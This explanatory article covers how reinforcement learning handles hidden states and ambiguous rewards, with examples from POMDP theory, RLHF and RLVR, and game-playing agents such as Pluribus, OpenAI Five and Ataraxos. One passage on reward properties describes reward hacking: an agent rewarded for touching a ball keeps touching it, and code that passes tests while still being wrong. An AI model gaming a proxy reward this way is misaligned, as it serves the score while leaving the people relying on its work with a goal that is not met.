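# Hidden States and Clear Rewards: What Reinforcement Learning Needs and What Happens Without It

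## The two assumptions behind successful reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program, called the agent, tries an action, receives a number that rates the result, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that received high numbers. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play Atari video games, Go and poker at a very high level, to steer balloons through the stratosphere and, more recently, to make language models better at mathematics and programming.

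In most of these successes, the designers could treat the agent's environment as a process with fixed rules, even when part of it was hidden, and could score success in a way nobody would dispute. How well reinforcement learning will work in medicine, law, finance or research depends partly on how much it needs each of these conditions.

### The learning loop

At each step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment responds with a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. The environment is everything outside the agent, and the state is its full situation at that moment, whether or not the agent can see it. The policy is the rule that turns what the agent has seen into an action. In current systems it is usually a neural network, and learning consists of adjusting its parameters. A rollout, often called an episode, is one complete attempt at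 a task, from start to final score.

The agent's objective is a high return, the sum of the rewards it collects. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, writes the return as

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86, and after 17 steps 0.84, so the agent gains slightly by finishing sooner. With γ = 0 only the next reward counts. An optimal policy is one with the highest possible expected return, that is, the highest average over everything that chance might do.

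In this loop, the agent gets only a number for what it did and has to find better actions by trying them, whereas a program that learns to classify photographs from labelled examples is given the right answer for each one. Reinforcement learning therefore depends heavily on that number, and on whether what the agent learns from one attempt still applies at the next.

### Visible and hidden states

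The basic mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). The agent sees the current state in full, and also knowing the earlier history would not improve predictions of what happens next. The agent may be uncertain about what an action will lead to, but not about the current state. Murphy points out that a designer can always make the earlier history irrelevant by including the entire past in the state. However, such a state never recurs within a run, which leaves less to learn from repetition.

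In many tasks the agent cannot see the state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, use the example of a robot that finds its way around a large office building with a map but with unreliable wheels and sensors. Their model for it is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which has six parts:

- S, the states: every situation the world could be in. For the robot, these are the places in the building where it might be.
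- A, the actions: everything the agent can do, such as moving forward or turning.
- Ω, the observations: everything the agent's senses can report, such as "corridor" or "corner".
- T, the transition probabilities: for each state and action, how likely each next state is. When the robot tries to move to the next intersection, it sometimes stays put or goes too far.
- O, the observation probabilities: for each action and the state it leads to, how likely each observation is. A T-junction sometimes looks like an L-junction.
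- R, the rewards: for each state and action, the reward the agent can expect at once.

An MDP is the special case in which the agent can always identify the state from its observation. Otherwise, the agent has to act on an estimate of the state, such as a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states.

The hidden part of the state can also be a fact about a person. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an online shop whose software has no access to a customer's age or gender, for privacy reasons, and must rely on its recent actions and observations.

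### What the model still takes for granted

A POMDP allows for hidden facts, but one of its assumptions is that there is a fixed set of possible states. In poker, for example, a hidden card must be one of the cards in the deck. The agent need not know the whole set at the start.

The model also assumes that the kinds of action and observation are known. In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2014) studied what happens when they are not. Undiscovered states cause little trouble as long as the agent knows what it can do, but undiscovered actions are a harder problem. They gave their agent a special "explore" action that sometimes reveals a new option, as when a mathematician searches for a new proof technique, and worked out how learning depends on the chance of a discovery. If that chance is too low, the agent can never learn to act near-optimally, even if it is told how many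 actions remain to be found. If the chance is somewhat higher, the agent can learn, but the time it needs may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The time stays manageable only when discoveries are likely enough.

The probabilities in T and O also stay the same throughout, but a designer can handle some kinds of change by treating what changes as hidden information. For example, many video games generate a new level for each attempt, and Murphy treats the level's settings as a hidden part of the state. This works because one fixed process generates all the levels, so it does not work for changes that follow no stable pattern. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that the usual assumptions rarely hold once a system is in real use, because markets move, regulators issue new rules, and the people who set the agent's goal change their minds about it.

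Finally, most learning methods rely on episodes that can be repeated. This assumption usually accompanies POMDPs, though it is not part of their definition. An expected return is an average, and the direct way to estimate it is to start again from a similar position many times. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025) observes that the celebrated systems, including AlphaGo, the Atari-playing DQN and Bowling's own poker program DeepStack, all had this advantage. The real world cannot be reset, and moving from MDPs to POMDPs does not change that. The paper proposes a looser model, which assumes only that each history of actions and observations gives some probabilities for the next observation. Evaluation then becomes harder. Bowling and Elelimy judge an agent by whether it would have done better with a modified policy in the situations it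 actually met. They concede that this measure cannot rank two agents against each other, since each will have met different situations.

### What makes a reward unambiguous

The other condition is that the reward is unambiguous. Reinforcement learning rests on what Richard Sutton called the reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal can be expressed as maximising a sum of numbers. Murphy comments that whether this is true depends on what one means by a goal. Even where a suitable number exists in principle, a training process needs one it can obtain in practice, and "unambiguous" covers several separate properties of that number.

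The learner has to receive the reward. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the standard model assumes this. In a monitored MDP, by contrast, the reward exists but the agent sees it only some of the time. This differs from a POMDP, where the agent sees the reward but the state is hidden. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, give the example of a household robot that waters plants and must carry on when the owners, who normally provide the feedback, are away.

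In their simulation, the robot could ask for monitoring for a small penalty, and it saw its reward only when it asked. An agent that counted missing rewards as zero kept asking at every step. Another, which discarded the steps where it couldn't see the reward, learned to ask whenever it watered a plant. An agent that learned to predict the missing rewards soon stopped asking and got the best results. However, such an agent can extrapolate wrongly to situations where nobody has ever scored it. If the reward is never visible, the agent cannot learn which policy is best, because any of them could be.

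A second property is consistency, which means that the same result should get the same score. Some randomness is acceptable if the odds stay fixed, because R can then stand for the average score. Consistency does not guarantee agreement among qualified judges, since an examiner may be perfectly consistent and still give marks that every colleague would contest.

The last property is that the score should rise only when the intended goal is better met. Murphy describes a football-playing agent that receives a reward for touching the ball. It may learn to touch the ball repeatedly instead of trying to win. The reward is prompt, consistent and easy to verify, but it measures contact with the ball rather than progress toward winning. The score used in training is a proxy reward, and reward hacking means raising it in ways that do not serve the goal.

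Few real scores have all of these properties. The table compares four scores, including the unit test, a short program that runs a piece of software and checks whether its output is right.

| Score | Does the learner always receive it? | Same result, same score? | Do qualified judges agree? | Does it rise only with the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win in a game | Yes, at the end of every game | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the goal is to win |
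| Unit test | Yes, where someone has written one | Nearly always | Yes, about whether the code passed | No: code can pass and still fail on cases the test leaves out |
| Client's rating | Only if the client gives one | No: it varies with the client and the day | Often not | No: clients also reward speed and a pleasant manner |
| Court verdict | Seldom, and often years later | Not reliably | Often not, hence appeals and dissents | No: it also depends on the evidence and the opposing lawyers |

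The verdict is an odd case because it is authoritative even when people dispute it. Once appeals run out, the losing side has to comply, though other judges may still think the court got it wrong.

### Two ways to reward a language model

When the agent is a language model, the model is the policy, its actions are the words it writes or the software tools it calls, and a rollout is a finished answer or piece of work. Most training uses one of two methods to supply the reward.

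According to the RLHF Book, an online textbook, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) emerged mainly as a way to deal with problems that are hard to specify, which are common wherever people's preferences are involved. The standard recipe is that of OpenAI's InstructGPT from March 2022. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes it in three steps. The developers first train the model to imitate answers written by people. Next they collect human comparisons of the model's outputs and train a second network, the reward model, to predict which output people would prefer. Finally they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to score well with the reward model. This solves the problem of delivering rewards, because the reward model can score any output at any time and is far more consistent than a crowd of raters. However, it does not make the raters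 agree with one another, and it measures their preferences, which may not match the goal.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task, a verifier compares the answer with an answer key or runs tests on the code, and the training algorithm makes successful attempts more likely. Kyars, in *What is RLVR?*, also counts formal validation, such as machine-checking a proof, as a possible source of reward. The method became prominent in January 2025 with R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Lambert recounts that in the first phase of that project, the developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, with no worked examples to imitate, using GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. He puts current training at around a million environments.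 He also cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, grew from 5% of the combined computing of Anthropic and OpenAI in early 2024 to 55% at the end of 2026.

### Contract review and three simpler cases

One example will recur in later sections. A language-model agent reviews a draft contract for a small manufacturer that plans to buy components from a single supplier for five years. The agent can read the draft, the company's older contracts and the emails in the file. It can flag a clause, redraft it, ask the client a question or approve the text.

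The client's priorities are hidden from it. The manufacturer may care far more about prompt delivery than about compensation for defects, but may never have said so or even thought about it. The supplier's intentions are hidden too. A clause that permits price increases may be routine, or the supplier may already be planning to use it. Some of what matters may not have occurred to anyone. Halpern and colleagues mention an insurance buyer who is unaware of some things that could go wrong, and a company signing a five-year contract is in much the same position.

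The score is no easier to define. The wording is only really tested if the parties have a dispute, perhaps in the fourth year and perhaps in court, and that may never happen. In the meantime, the developers could use the client's rating, a senior lawyer's opinion or a rubric reward, which adds up marks against a list of written criteria. These are all proxies, and they can produce different scores for the same draft.

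Three simpler tasks help separate the two difficulties. In chess, both players see the whole position, and the rules determine who has won. Neither player knows the other's plans, but the position and a few facts about earlier moves, such as whether the king has moved, determine which moves are legal. Poker hides part of the state but still has a clear score. Murphy illustrates this with Kuhn poker, a miniature version with only a jack, a queen and a king, in which two players each put in a chip and get one card. A player with the queen can't tell whether the opponent has the jack or the king, but at the end both players know exactly how many chips they won or lost.

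A published essay, by contrast, has a visible state but an ambiguous reward. The writer and readers see the same full text, but readers disagree about its quality. Kyars calls writing "extremely unverifiable". Readers' tastes could also be considered a hidden state, but the table below counts them as part of the reward's ambiguity.

| | Clear reward | Ambiguous reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible state** | Chess | A published essay |
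| **Hidden state** | Poker | Contract review |

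## How an agent acts on a state it cannot see

An agent that responds only to its latest observation has to do the same thing in every situation that looks the same. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the robot in the office building would then make the same move at every junction that looked the same, whichever floor it was on. The usual name for this problem is perceptual aliasing.

*Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Hidden State* (Hasinoff, 2003) gives a minimal example with two actions and two states that look identical to the agent. Each action is right in one state and wrong in the other. The right action earns 1 and moves the agent to the other state, while the wrong action earns −1 and leaves it where it is. An agent that always chooses the same action earns 1 at most once and then loses 1 at every step. An agent that chooses at random earns 0 on average. An agent that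 remembers its last action can alternate between the two and earn 1 at every step after the first.

In general, the best policy depends on the whole history of actions and observations, because any earlier clue may help the agent tell two situations apart. But with three actions and two possible observations at each step, there are already about 60 million possible histories after ten steps, too many to learn about one by one.

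### The belief update

A belief state reduces the history to one probability for each hidden state. Suppose the agent holds belief b, takes action a and receives observation o. Its new belief in state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The agent applies Bayes' rule once per step. In the sum, it uses the transition probabilities T to predict where the action has led. The observation probabilities O then give more weight to states that would explain what the agent saw, and the division makes the results add up to 1.

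Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate how an agent can estimate a state it cannot see with a corridor of four squares, the third of which is the goal. The other three look alike, and a robot is equally likely to start in any of them. It tries to move east. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a robot that runs into the end of the corridor stays put. After the move, but before the robot looks around, the probabilities for the four squares are 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3. It does not see the goal, which rules out the third square and changes the probabilities to 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. If it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probability of the fourth square rises to 0.736, so the robot has a fairly good idea of where it is even though it made the same observation both times.

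The new belief depends only on the old belief, the latest action and the latest observation. If the agent has computed it correctly, no further detail of the history would improve its predictions. This restores the Markov property, and the agent can treat its own belief as the fully visible state of a new MDP. The reward in this "belief MDP" is the average of the original rewards, weighted by the belief:

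ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a)

An optimal policy for the belief MDP is also optimal for the original problem.

Although the formula seems to reward the agent merely for believing that it is in a good state, Kaelbling and colleagues explain that this does no harm as long as T and O are correct, because the belief then matches the true probabilities. This is one reason a fixed structure matters. If someone rebuilds the corridors and the robot keeps using the old map, its beliefs will be wrong, and so will the values it assigns to its actions.

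### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues also describe a small problem in which the agent must decide how much to find out before it acts. The agent stands in front of two doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. It gains 10 for opening the door with the reward and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, which lowers its total reward by 1. It then hears a growl from the tiger's side with probability 0.85 and from the other side with probability 0.15.

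At first, each door is equally likely to hide the tiger, so opening one is worth (10 − 100)/2 = −45 on average. After one growl from the left, the belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.85. Opening the right-hand door is now worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, which is still a loss. After a second growl from the left, the belief is 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97, and opening the right-hand door is worth about +6.7. Growls from opposite sides cancel out, so only the difference between the two counts matters.

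| Growls ahead on one side | Belief that the tiger is there | Value of opening the other door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

The best policy over the long run is to listen until one side is two growls ahead. This takes 2.7 listens on average, and the agent gains about 4 per round after subtracting the penalty for listening. If there were only one round, it would be worth listening until one side was three growls ahead. But after the agent opens a door, the tiger is placed at random again and a new round begins, so extra listening also delays later rewards.

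A learning algorithm can learn from returns alone that information is valuable. Listening always gives an immediate reward of −1, but attempts in which the agent listens enough end with higher returns. The POMDP model does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information. In contract review, asking the manufacturer whether delivery matters more than compensation is a kind of listening. It takes up the client's time, but it is worthwhile if the answer is likely enough to change the draft.

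The agent can learn this only if it has a memory. An agent that acts on the latest growl alone has at most an 85% chance of choosing the right door, so each door it opens loses at least 6.5 on average. Its best policy is to listen forever, which loses 1 per step.

The agent also needs to receive the penalty. If it never received the 100-point loss, opening a door at random would appear to yield 5 points on average. Listening once before each opening would appear to yield 8.5 − 1 = 7.5 points, but it would take two steps instead of one. The agent would therefore learn to open doors without listening. An agent that reviews contracts could similarly learn not to ask questions if its score never included the loss from a bad clause.

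The agent also needs to listen more when its observations are less accurate. If listening is only 65% accurate, Kaelbling and colleagues find that the agent should wait until it has heard five more growls from one side than from the other. That takes about 15 listens on average, and the agent has to keep track of larger differences between the two counts.

### Memory in place of an exact belief

To compute an exact belief, the agent needs to know all the possible states and all the probabilities in T and O. Even then, finding the best policy is hard. According to Hasinoff, the best exact algorithms in 2003 could not handle more than a few dozen states.

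Often the agent can act without computing the belief. In the tiger problem, it only has to count how many more growls have come from one side than from the other. Kaelbling and colleagues show that an exact solution can sometimes be converted into a small machine, like this counter, that acts optimally without calculating probabilities.

Hasinoff describes an early method of learning what to do from stored experience, called nearest sequence memory (1995). The agent looks for past moments that followed a run of actions and observations similar to its most recent one, then chooses the action with the best average result at those moments. The method quickly found good policies for simple mazes with many look-alike places, but it handled noise badly, and Hasinoff expected it to struggle when an important clue lay far in the past.

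Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks for the same purpose. A recurrent network carries a list of numbers from step to step and updates it with each new observation, much as an agent updates a belief. A transformer can keep earlier observations available and weight each one by its relevance to the current decision, a mechanism called attention. In both cases, training adjusts the memory and the policy together to increase the return. The designers do not have to supply T or O, but the network may not remember everything that matters.

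*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a very large example. The program, OpenAI Five, played a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. The policy based each action on the history of observations, and a recurrent memory with 4,096 units accounted for 84% of the network's roughly 159 million parameters. In training, the corrections to the memory reached back only 16 steps at a time, or about two seconds of play, yet the program learned to play whole matches of about 20,000 steps well.

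### Bluffing and self-play

In a game, what an observation reveals also depends on how the opponent plays. Suppose a player in Kuhn poker has the queen and checks, and the opponent bets. The opponent was equally likely to be dealt the jack or the king. If the opponent always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack a fraction β of the time, the chance that the bet is a bluff is β / (1 + β). Calling risks one chip to win three, so it breaks even when that chance is 1/4, which happens when β = 1/3. The player should always call if the opponent bluffs more often than that and always fold if the opponent bluffs less often.

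An opponent who bluffs exactly a third of the time gives the player nothing to exploit. When no player can gain by changing strategy alone, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Programs usually search for one through self-play, in which copies of the program play one another and learn from the results. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) explains that sound self-play methods converge to an equilibrium in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. If the game is also balanced, an equilibrium strategy does not lose on average to any opponent, so the program does not need to know how people play.

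Pluribus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm introduced in 2019, learned six-player no-limit Texas hold'em through self-play. The other players' cards were hidden, and the score was the number of chips won or lost. The program recorded how much better each alternative action would have done, a quantity called regret, and gradually shifted towards the actions with the most regret. It worked out its basic strategy in eight days on a single server, then refined it by searching ahead during play. It beat professional players over 10,000 hands. The evidence for its success is empirical, because the guarantee for two players does not extend to six.

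### StarCraft II and Dota 2

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) observe in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* that StarCraft II and Dota 2 have far more possible actions than chess or poker, and that developers of earlier programs for them had relied on extra help, using human data for StarCraft and a hand-made reward for Dota.

AlphaStar, which DeepMind presented in 2019, first learned to imitate recorded human games of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build armies and cannot see most of what their opponents are doing. It then trained for 44 days against a league of other versions of itself, some of which specialised in finding weaknesses. It was rewarded for winning, with a bonus for following strategies that people had used. During training, a second network called a critic estimated how likely the current position was to lead to a win, which let the algorithm judge whether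 an action did better than expected. The critic was also given information about the opponent's side, but it was used only in training, so the finished program played without that information. AlphaStar placed above 99.8% of the game's ranked human players.

Berner and colleagues wanted OpenAI Five to maximise its chance of winning, but their reward also gave credit for events along the way, such as collecting resources, and took account of characters dying. They subtracted the other team's reward, so one side could gain only at the other's expense. They designed this reward at the start, from their knowledge of the game, and report that the extra signals were important for successful training. The program trained for 180 days over ten months. In April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0 and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. Those wins include 3,140 games that human teams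 abandoned, but only 29 of the 3,193 teams beat it.

OpenAI Five achieved these results with only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and hand-written rules decided which items to buy. The game also changed during the project, and the developers switched to a new version eight days before the championship match. Over the ten months, they modified the network more than twenty times so that it could keep learning without starting again. Training can therefore continue through some rule changes, at least when the developers know about each change and can run many more games afterwards.

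Hand-made rewards are not always necessary. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a transformer for another real-time strategy game with hidden information, using a reward based only on winning or losing. After seven days on four graphics processors (GPUs), it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. In another version of the paper, Straka and Schmid say they also dropped the imitation of human play. But Generals.io is much simpler than Dota 2, and their simulator could run over 40 million frames per second.

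### Stratego

In Stratego, two players secretly arrange 40 pieces each and try to capture the other's flag. Each player can see where the opponent's pieces are but not what they are. In Texas hold'em, an opponent can have 1,225 pairs of cards, given the two that a player holds, while one side's Stratego pieces can be arranged in about 10³³ ways. In *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026), Gabriele Farina, one of the researchers behind the strongest Stratego program, says that techniques developed for games like poker could not scale to that many possibilities.

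DeepMind's program DeepNash learned Stratego through self-play and did not look ahead during play. DeepMind (2022) reported that the program had reached an all-time top-three ranking on Gravon, the largest online Stratego platform. The results for Ataraxos, the program that Farina worked on, appeared in *Nature* in September 2026. According to an Ars Technica article quoted in Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), Ataraxos played 163 million games against itself, about 34 times fewer than DeepNash. The researchers made large adjustments early in training and small ones later, because self-play with hidden information tends to cycle through the same strategies.

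Ataraxos also returns to an explicit belief, but a learned one. A second network predicts the identities of the hidden pieces from how the opponent has moved them. Before each move, the program samples plausible arrangements of those pieces, so it never has to list them all. It plays out candidate moves in each sampled arrangement and chooses the move that does best. Training took a week on 16 GPUs for the main network and four days on four GPUs for the belief network.

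AtaraxosAI's match archive, *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, records 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws for the program against the four-time world champion. Twenty games against one person is a small sample, but the margin is very large for a game whose top players are usually closely matched. Niemeijer also knew the program would not adapt, so he could look for weaknesses from one game to the next.

Planning has also worked in other games with hidden pieces. *General Search Techniques Without Common Knowledge for Imperfect-Information Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) presents Obscuro, a search-based program that plays Fog of War chess better than the best humans. In this game, much of the opponent's position is hidden.

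| Game and program | What was hidden | Reward in training | Did it learn from human games? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-player poker: Pluribus | The other players' cards | Chips won or lost | No |
| StarCraft II: AlphaStar | Enemy units and buildings out of sight | Win or loss, plus a bonus for human-like strategies | Yes |
| Dota 2: OpenAI Five | Parts of the map away from its own side | Win or loss, plus hand-made signals | No |
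| Generals.io: Straka and colleagues' agent | Parts of the map out of sight | Win or loss | No |
| Stratego: Ataraxos | The identities of enemy pieces | Win or loss | No |

### Diplomacy, where self-play was not enough

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. In the "no-press" version, they cannot talk to one another. Everyone can see the map, but all players choose their orders at the same time, so nobody knows what the others are about to do. The scoring is as clear as in poker. A player wins by controlling 18 of the 34 supply centres. If the remaining players agree to a draw, the scoring system used by Bakhtin and colleagues gives each a share proportional to the square of their number of centres. Three players with 15, 10 and 9 centres would get 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20.

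Players still need to cooperate. For example, a unit can support another player's attack, but the support is useless unless the other player makes that attack.

Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program called DORA on this game through self-play, with no human data. They first tried a two-player version, France against Austria, with the same map and victory condition, and DORA became superhuman. In the seven-player game, DORA's results depended on the other players. A program based on human data did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, but a single copy of DORA did poorly against six such programs.

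The likely reason is that the seven-player game has several equilibria. Driving, for example, works equally well whether everyone keeps left or everyone keeps right, but a driver who has only practised on the left is a danger in a country that drives on the right. DORA had learned habits that worked with copies of itself but did not fit those of players who had learned from people.

So the problem lay in the environment, not the score. For any one player, the other six are part of the environment because their moves affect what happens next. Self-play replaced them with copies of the program, and the reward correctly measured success in games with those copies. This substitution is safe in a purely competitive two-player game, because an equilibrium strategy holds up against any opponent. Games that involve cooperation offer no such guarantee, and the 2022 Diplomacy paper notes that even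 infinite computing power would not provide one. It adds that if the players could talk, a program trained only with itself would almost certainly not end up using English.

The paper's own program, Diplodocus, therefore started from human games. The developers first trained a network to predict what people would do, and then ran self-play with a penalty for moving too far from those predictions. In simplified form, the program maximised

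expected score − λ × (distance from the human policy)

where the distance is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A large λ keeps the program close to human play, and a small one gives it more freedom to look for better moves. The developers tested two versions in a 200-game tournament with human players who included experts. Both had higher average scores than every person who had played more than two games.

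## When hidden state defeats learning

Programs have learned to play poker, Stratego and Dota 2 well, although all three games hide part of their state. But no algorithm could do well in every POMDP. Even an agent with a perfect model of its environment may be unable to compute a good policy in a reasonable time, and one that has to learn from experience may also need an impossible number of attempts.

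### Planning with a known model

Planning means computing a policy from a model that is already fully known. This is easy in an MDP. If the numbers of states, actions and steps are each at most K, the computing time grows no faster than K⁴, as Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) note in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*.

Planning is much harder in POMDPs. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that it is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and a PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any of them. Such problems are even less likely to have a fast algorithm than NP-complete problems, which include many hard scheduling and routing problems.

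Settling for an approximate answer does not help in general. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) cites proofs that finding a policy within a fixed distance of the best one is also PSPACE-hard. The policy may be too long to write down, because it can require a different action for every possible history.

### The combination lock

Learning can be infeasible even when planning is easy. Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, proved that with K actions and H steps, any algorithm needs on the order of K^H/ε² episodes in the worst case to come within ε of the best policy. This holds even when state transitions are deterministic and there are only 2H states.

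*When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard example, a combination lock. Suppose the agent chooses between two actions 30 times in a row, and only one sequence opens the lock. The hidden state is "good" as long as every choice has been right. After one mistake it turns "bad" and stays bad. The two states look identical until the end, when the agent gets a reward of 1 if the lock has opened and 0 otherwise.

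There are 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible sequences. An agent that never repeats a sequence needs about 537 million attempts on average. Ten more steps would multiply both numbers by about a thousand.

The reward in this example is unambiguous, but a failed attempt rules out only one sequence and does not show which choice was wrong. A larger memory would not help, because the observations contain nothing worth remembering. But an agent that had the model could read the combination directly from it.

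### How much the observations have to reveal

Liu and colleagues proposed a condition that excludes such cases. For each step, they arrange the observation probabilities in a matrix with one column for each hidden state and one row for each observation. This matrix converts a belief about the state into the probabilities of what the agent will observe. The POMDP is "weakly revealing" if, for some α above zero, the matrix's smallest singular value is at least α at every step. Roughly, this value measures how much of the difference between two beliefs still shows in the observations in the worst case. If it is zero, at least two different beliefs give the same observation probabilities.

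A sensor that distinguishes two states with accuracy q has a matrix with rows (q, 1 − q) and (1 − q, q), and its singular values are 1 and |2q − 1|. In the tiger problem, listening is 85% accurate, so the smaller value is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7. At 50% accuracy, that value would be zero and the growls would be useless. For a sensor that is always wrong, it is 1, because the agent can reverse the readings.

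For weakly revealing POMDPs, Liu and colleagues designed an algorithm that repeats three steps:

1. Keep every model under which the data so far are almost as likely as under the best-fitting model.
2. Among these, choose the model that allows the highest return, and compute the best policy for it.
3. Follow that policy for one episode and add the result to the data.

The method uses maximum likelihood in the first step and optimism in the second. If the optimistic model is right about the return, the agent already has a near-optimal policy. Otherwise, the agent will eventually observe things that are unlikely under that model and discard it. Without the condition, a wrong model of the hidden states could fit the observations forever.

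The number of episodes this takes is polynomial in the numbers of states, actions, observations and steps and in 1/α, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of each. It also grows roughly with 1/ε², so halving the distance from the best policy takes about four times as many episodes. However, the second step requires planning for a whole set of models, and a simple implementation would take exponential time. Liu and colleagues thus reduced the experience the agent needs but left the computing problem unsolved.

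In *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied how much such guarantees could be improved. The best one they cite grows with 1/α², and they proved that no algorithm can avoid this growth in the hardest cases. For the two-state sensor, the guarantee changes with accuracy as follows.

| Accuracy of the sensor | α | Episodes in the guarantee, compared with a perfect sensor |
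|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 85% | 0.7 | 2 times as many |
| 65% | 0.3 | 11 times as many |
| 55% | 0.1 | 100 times as many |
| 50% | 0 | No guarantee |

Sometimes a single observation is not enough to reveal the state, but several steps together would be. In the tiger problem, for example, the agent hears a growl only if it listens. Liu and colleagues extended their method to this case, but the number of episodes required rises steeply with the number of steps. If the agent needs m observations in a row and has to take the right actions between them, then in the worst case it needs at least A^(m−1) episodes, where A is the number of actions. The agent has to search for the right sequence of actions within the larger task, as it would with a combination lock.

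Chen and colleagues also found that, in the multi-step case, the number of episodes needed grows at least with S^1.5, where S is the number of hidden states, whereas in an MDP it grows with S. The total reward the agent loses while learning over T episodes is at least on the order of T^(2/3), compared with √T when every observation is informative. For a million episodes, ignoring all other factors, that is 10,000 rather than 1,000.

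### Informative observations and planning

Informative observations also make planning easier. Golowich and colleagues assume a condition called observability, which is very similar to the weakly revealing condition. It requires different mixtures of states to look different, not just different individual states. Under this condition, new observations soon correct an agent's wrong initial belief. The agent can therefore act almost optimally using only a short window of recent actions and observations, so the planner has far fewer histories to consider.

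Their algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which means the exponent grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. For a problem of size n = 1,000, n³ is 10⁹, n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰ and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹. Quasi-polynomial time is thus much shorter than exponential time but can still be far too long. Golowich and colleagues also proved, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022), by the same group, then gave an algorithm that learns in quasi-polynomial time without being given a model.

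The condition does not restrict how the hidden state changes. Golowich and colleagues see this as an advantage, because designers often cannot change how a system behaves but can add better sensors.

Dobson and colleagues have since weakened the condition. They require only a decoder that guesses the state from one observation and is right with probability at least ρ in every state. If ρ is 0.5, the chance that seven guesses in a row are all wrong is below 1%. The planner cannot identify which guess was right, but it can track the probabilities. Designers can also check this condition quickly, whereas computing the exact degree of observability is NP-hard.

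However, this planning result does not carry over to learning. The combination lock has only two possible states at each step, so a coin flip guesses the state correctly half the time. The lock therefore meets the condition with ρ = 0.5, but a learner still faces a billion sequences.

### Training with privileged information

Developers often train agents in a simulator, which keeps track of the full state. They can use this privileged information during training even if the finished agent won't have it. In the combination lock, a learner that could see afterwards which states it had passed through would know where it made its first mistake. Since there are only two actions, it would also know the right choice at that step, so it would open the lock within 31 attempts.

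*Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier proofs that seeing the states after each episode keeps the number of episodes needed for learning polynomial, even if the observations are uninformative. Planning remains as hard as before. The paper itself studies two methods that use the hidden state during the episode.

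One method is to show the hidden state to the critic, as AlphaStar's developers did, while the policy sees only the history. The critic needs the history too, or its estimates will be biased. In the tiger problem, for example, the state "tiger on the left" is worth more to an agent that has heard three growls from the left than to one that has heard none. Cai and colleagues proved that the simplest form of this method can need more than a polynomial number of episodes, even with informative observations. They designed a version that also learns to estimate beliefs and needs only a polynomial number of episodes.

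The other method, distillation, trains a teacher that sees the state, then trains a pupil that does not see it to copy the teacher. The teacher learns quickly because it only has to solve an MDP. The pupil learns from the teacher's action in each situation instead of having to discover good actions from rewards.

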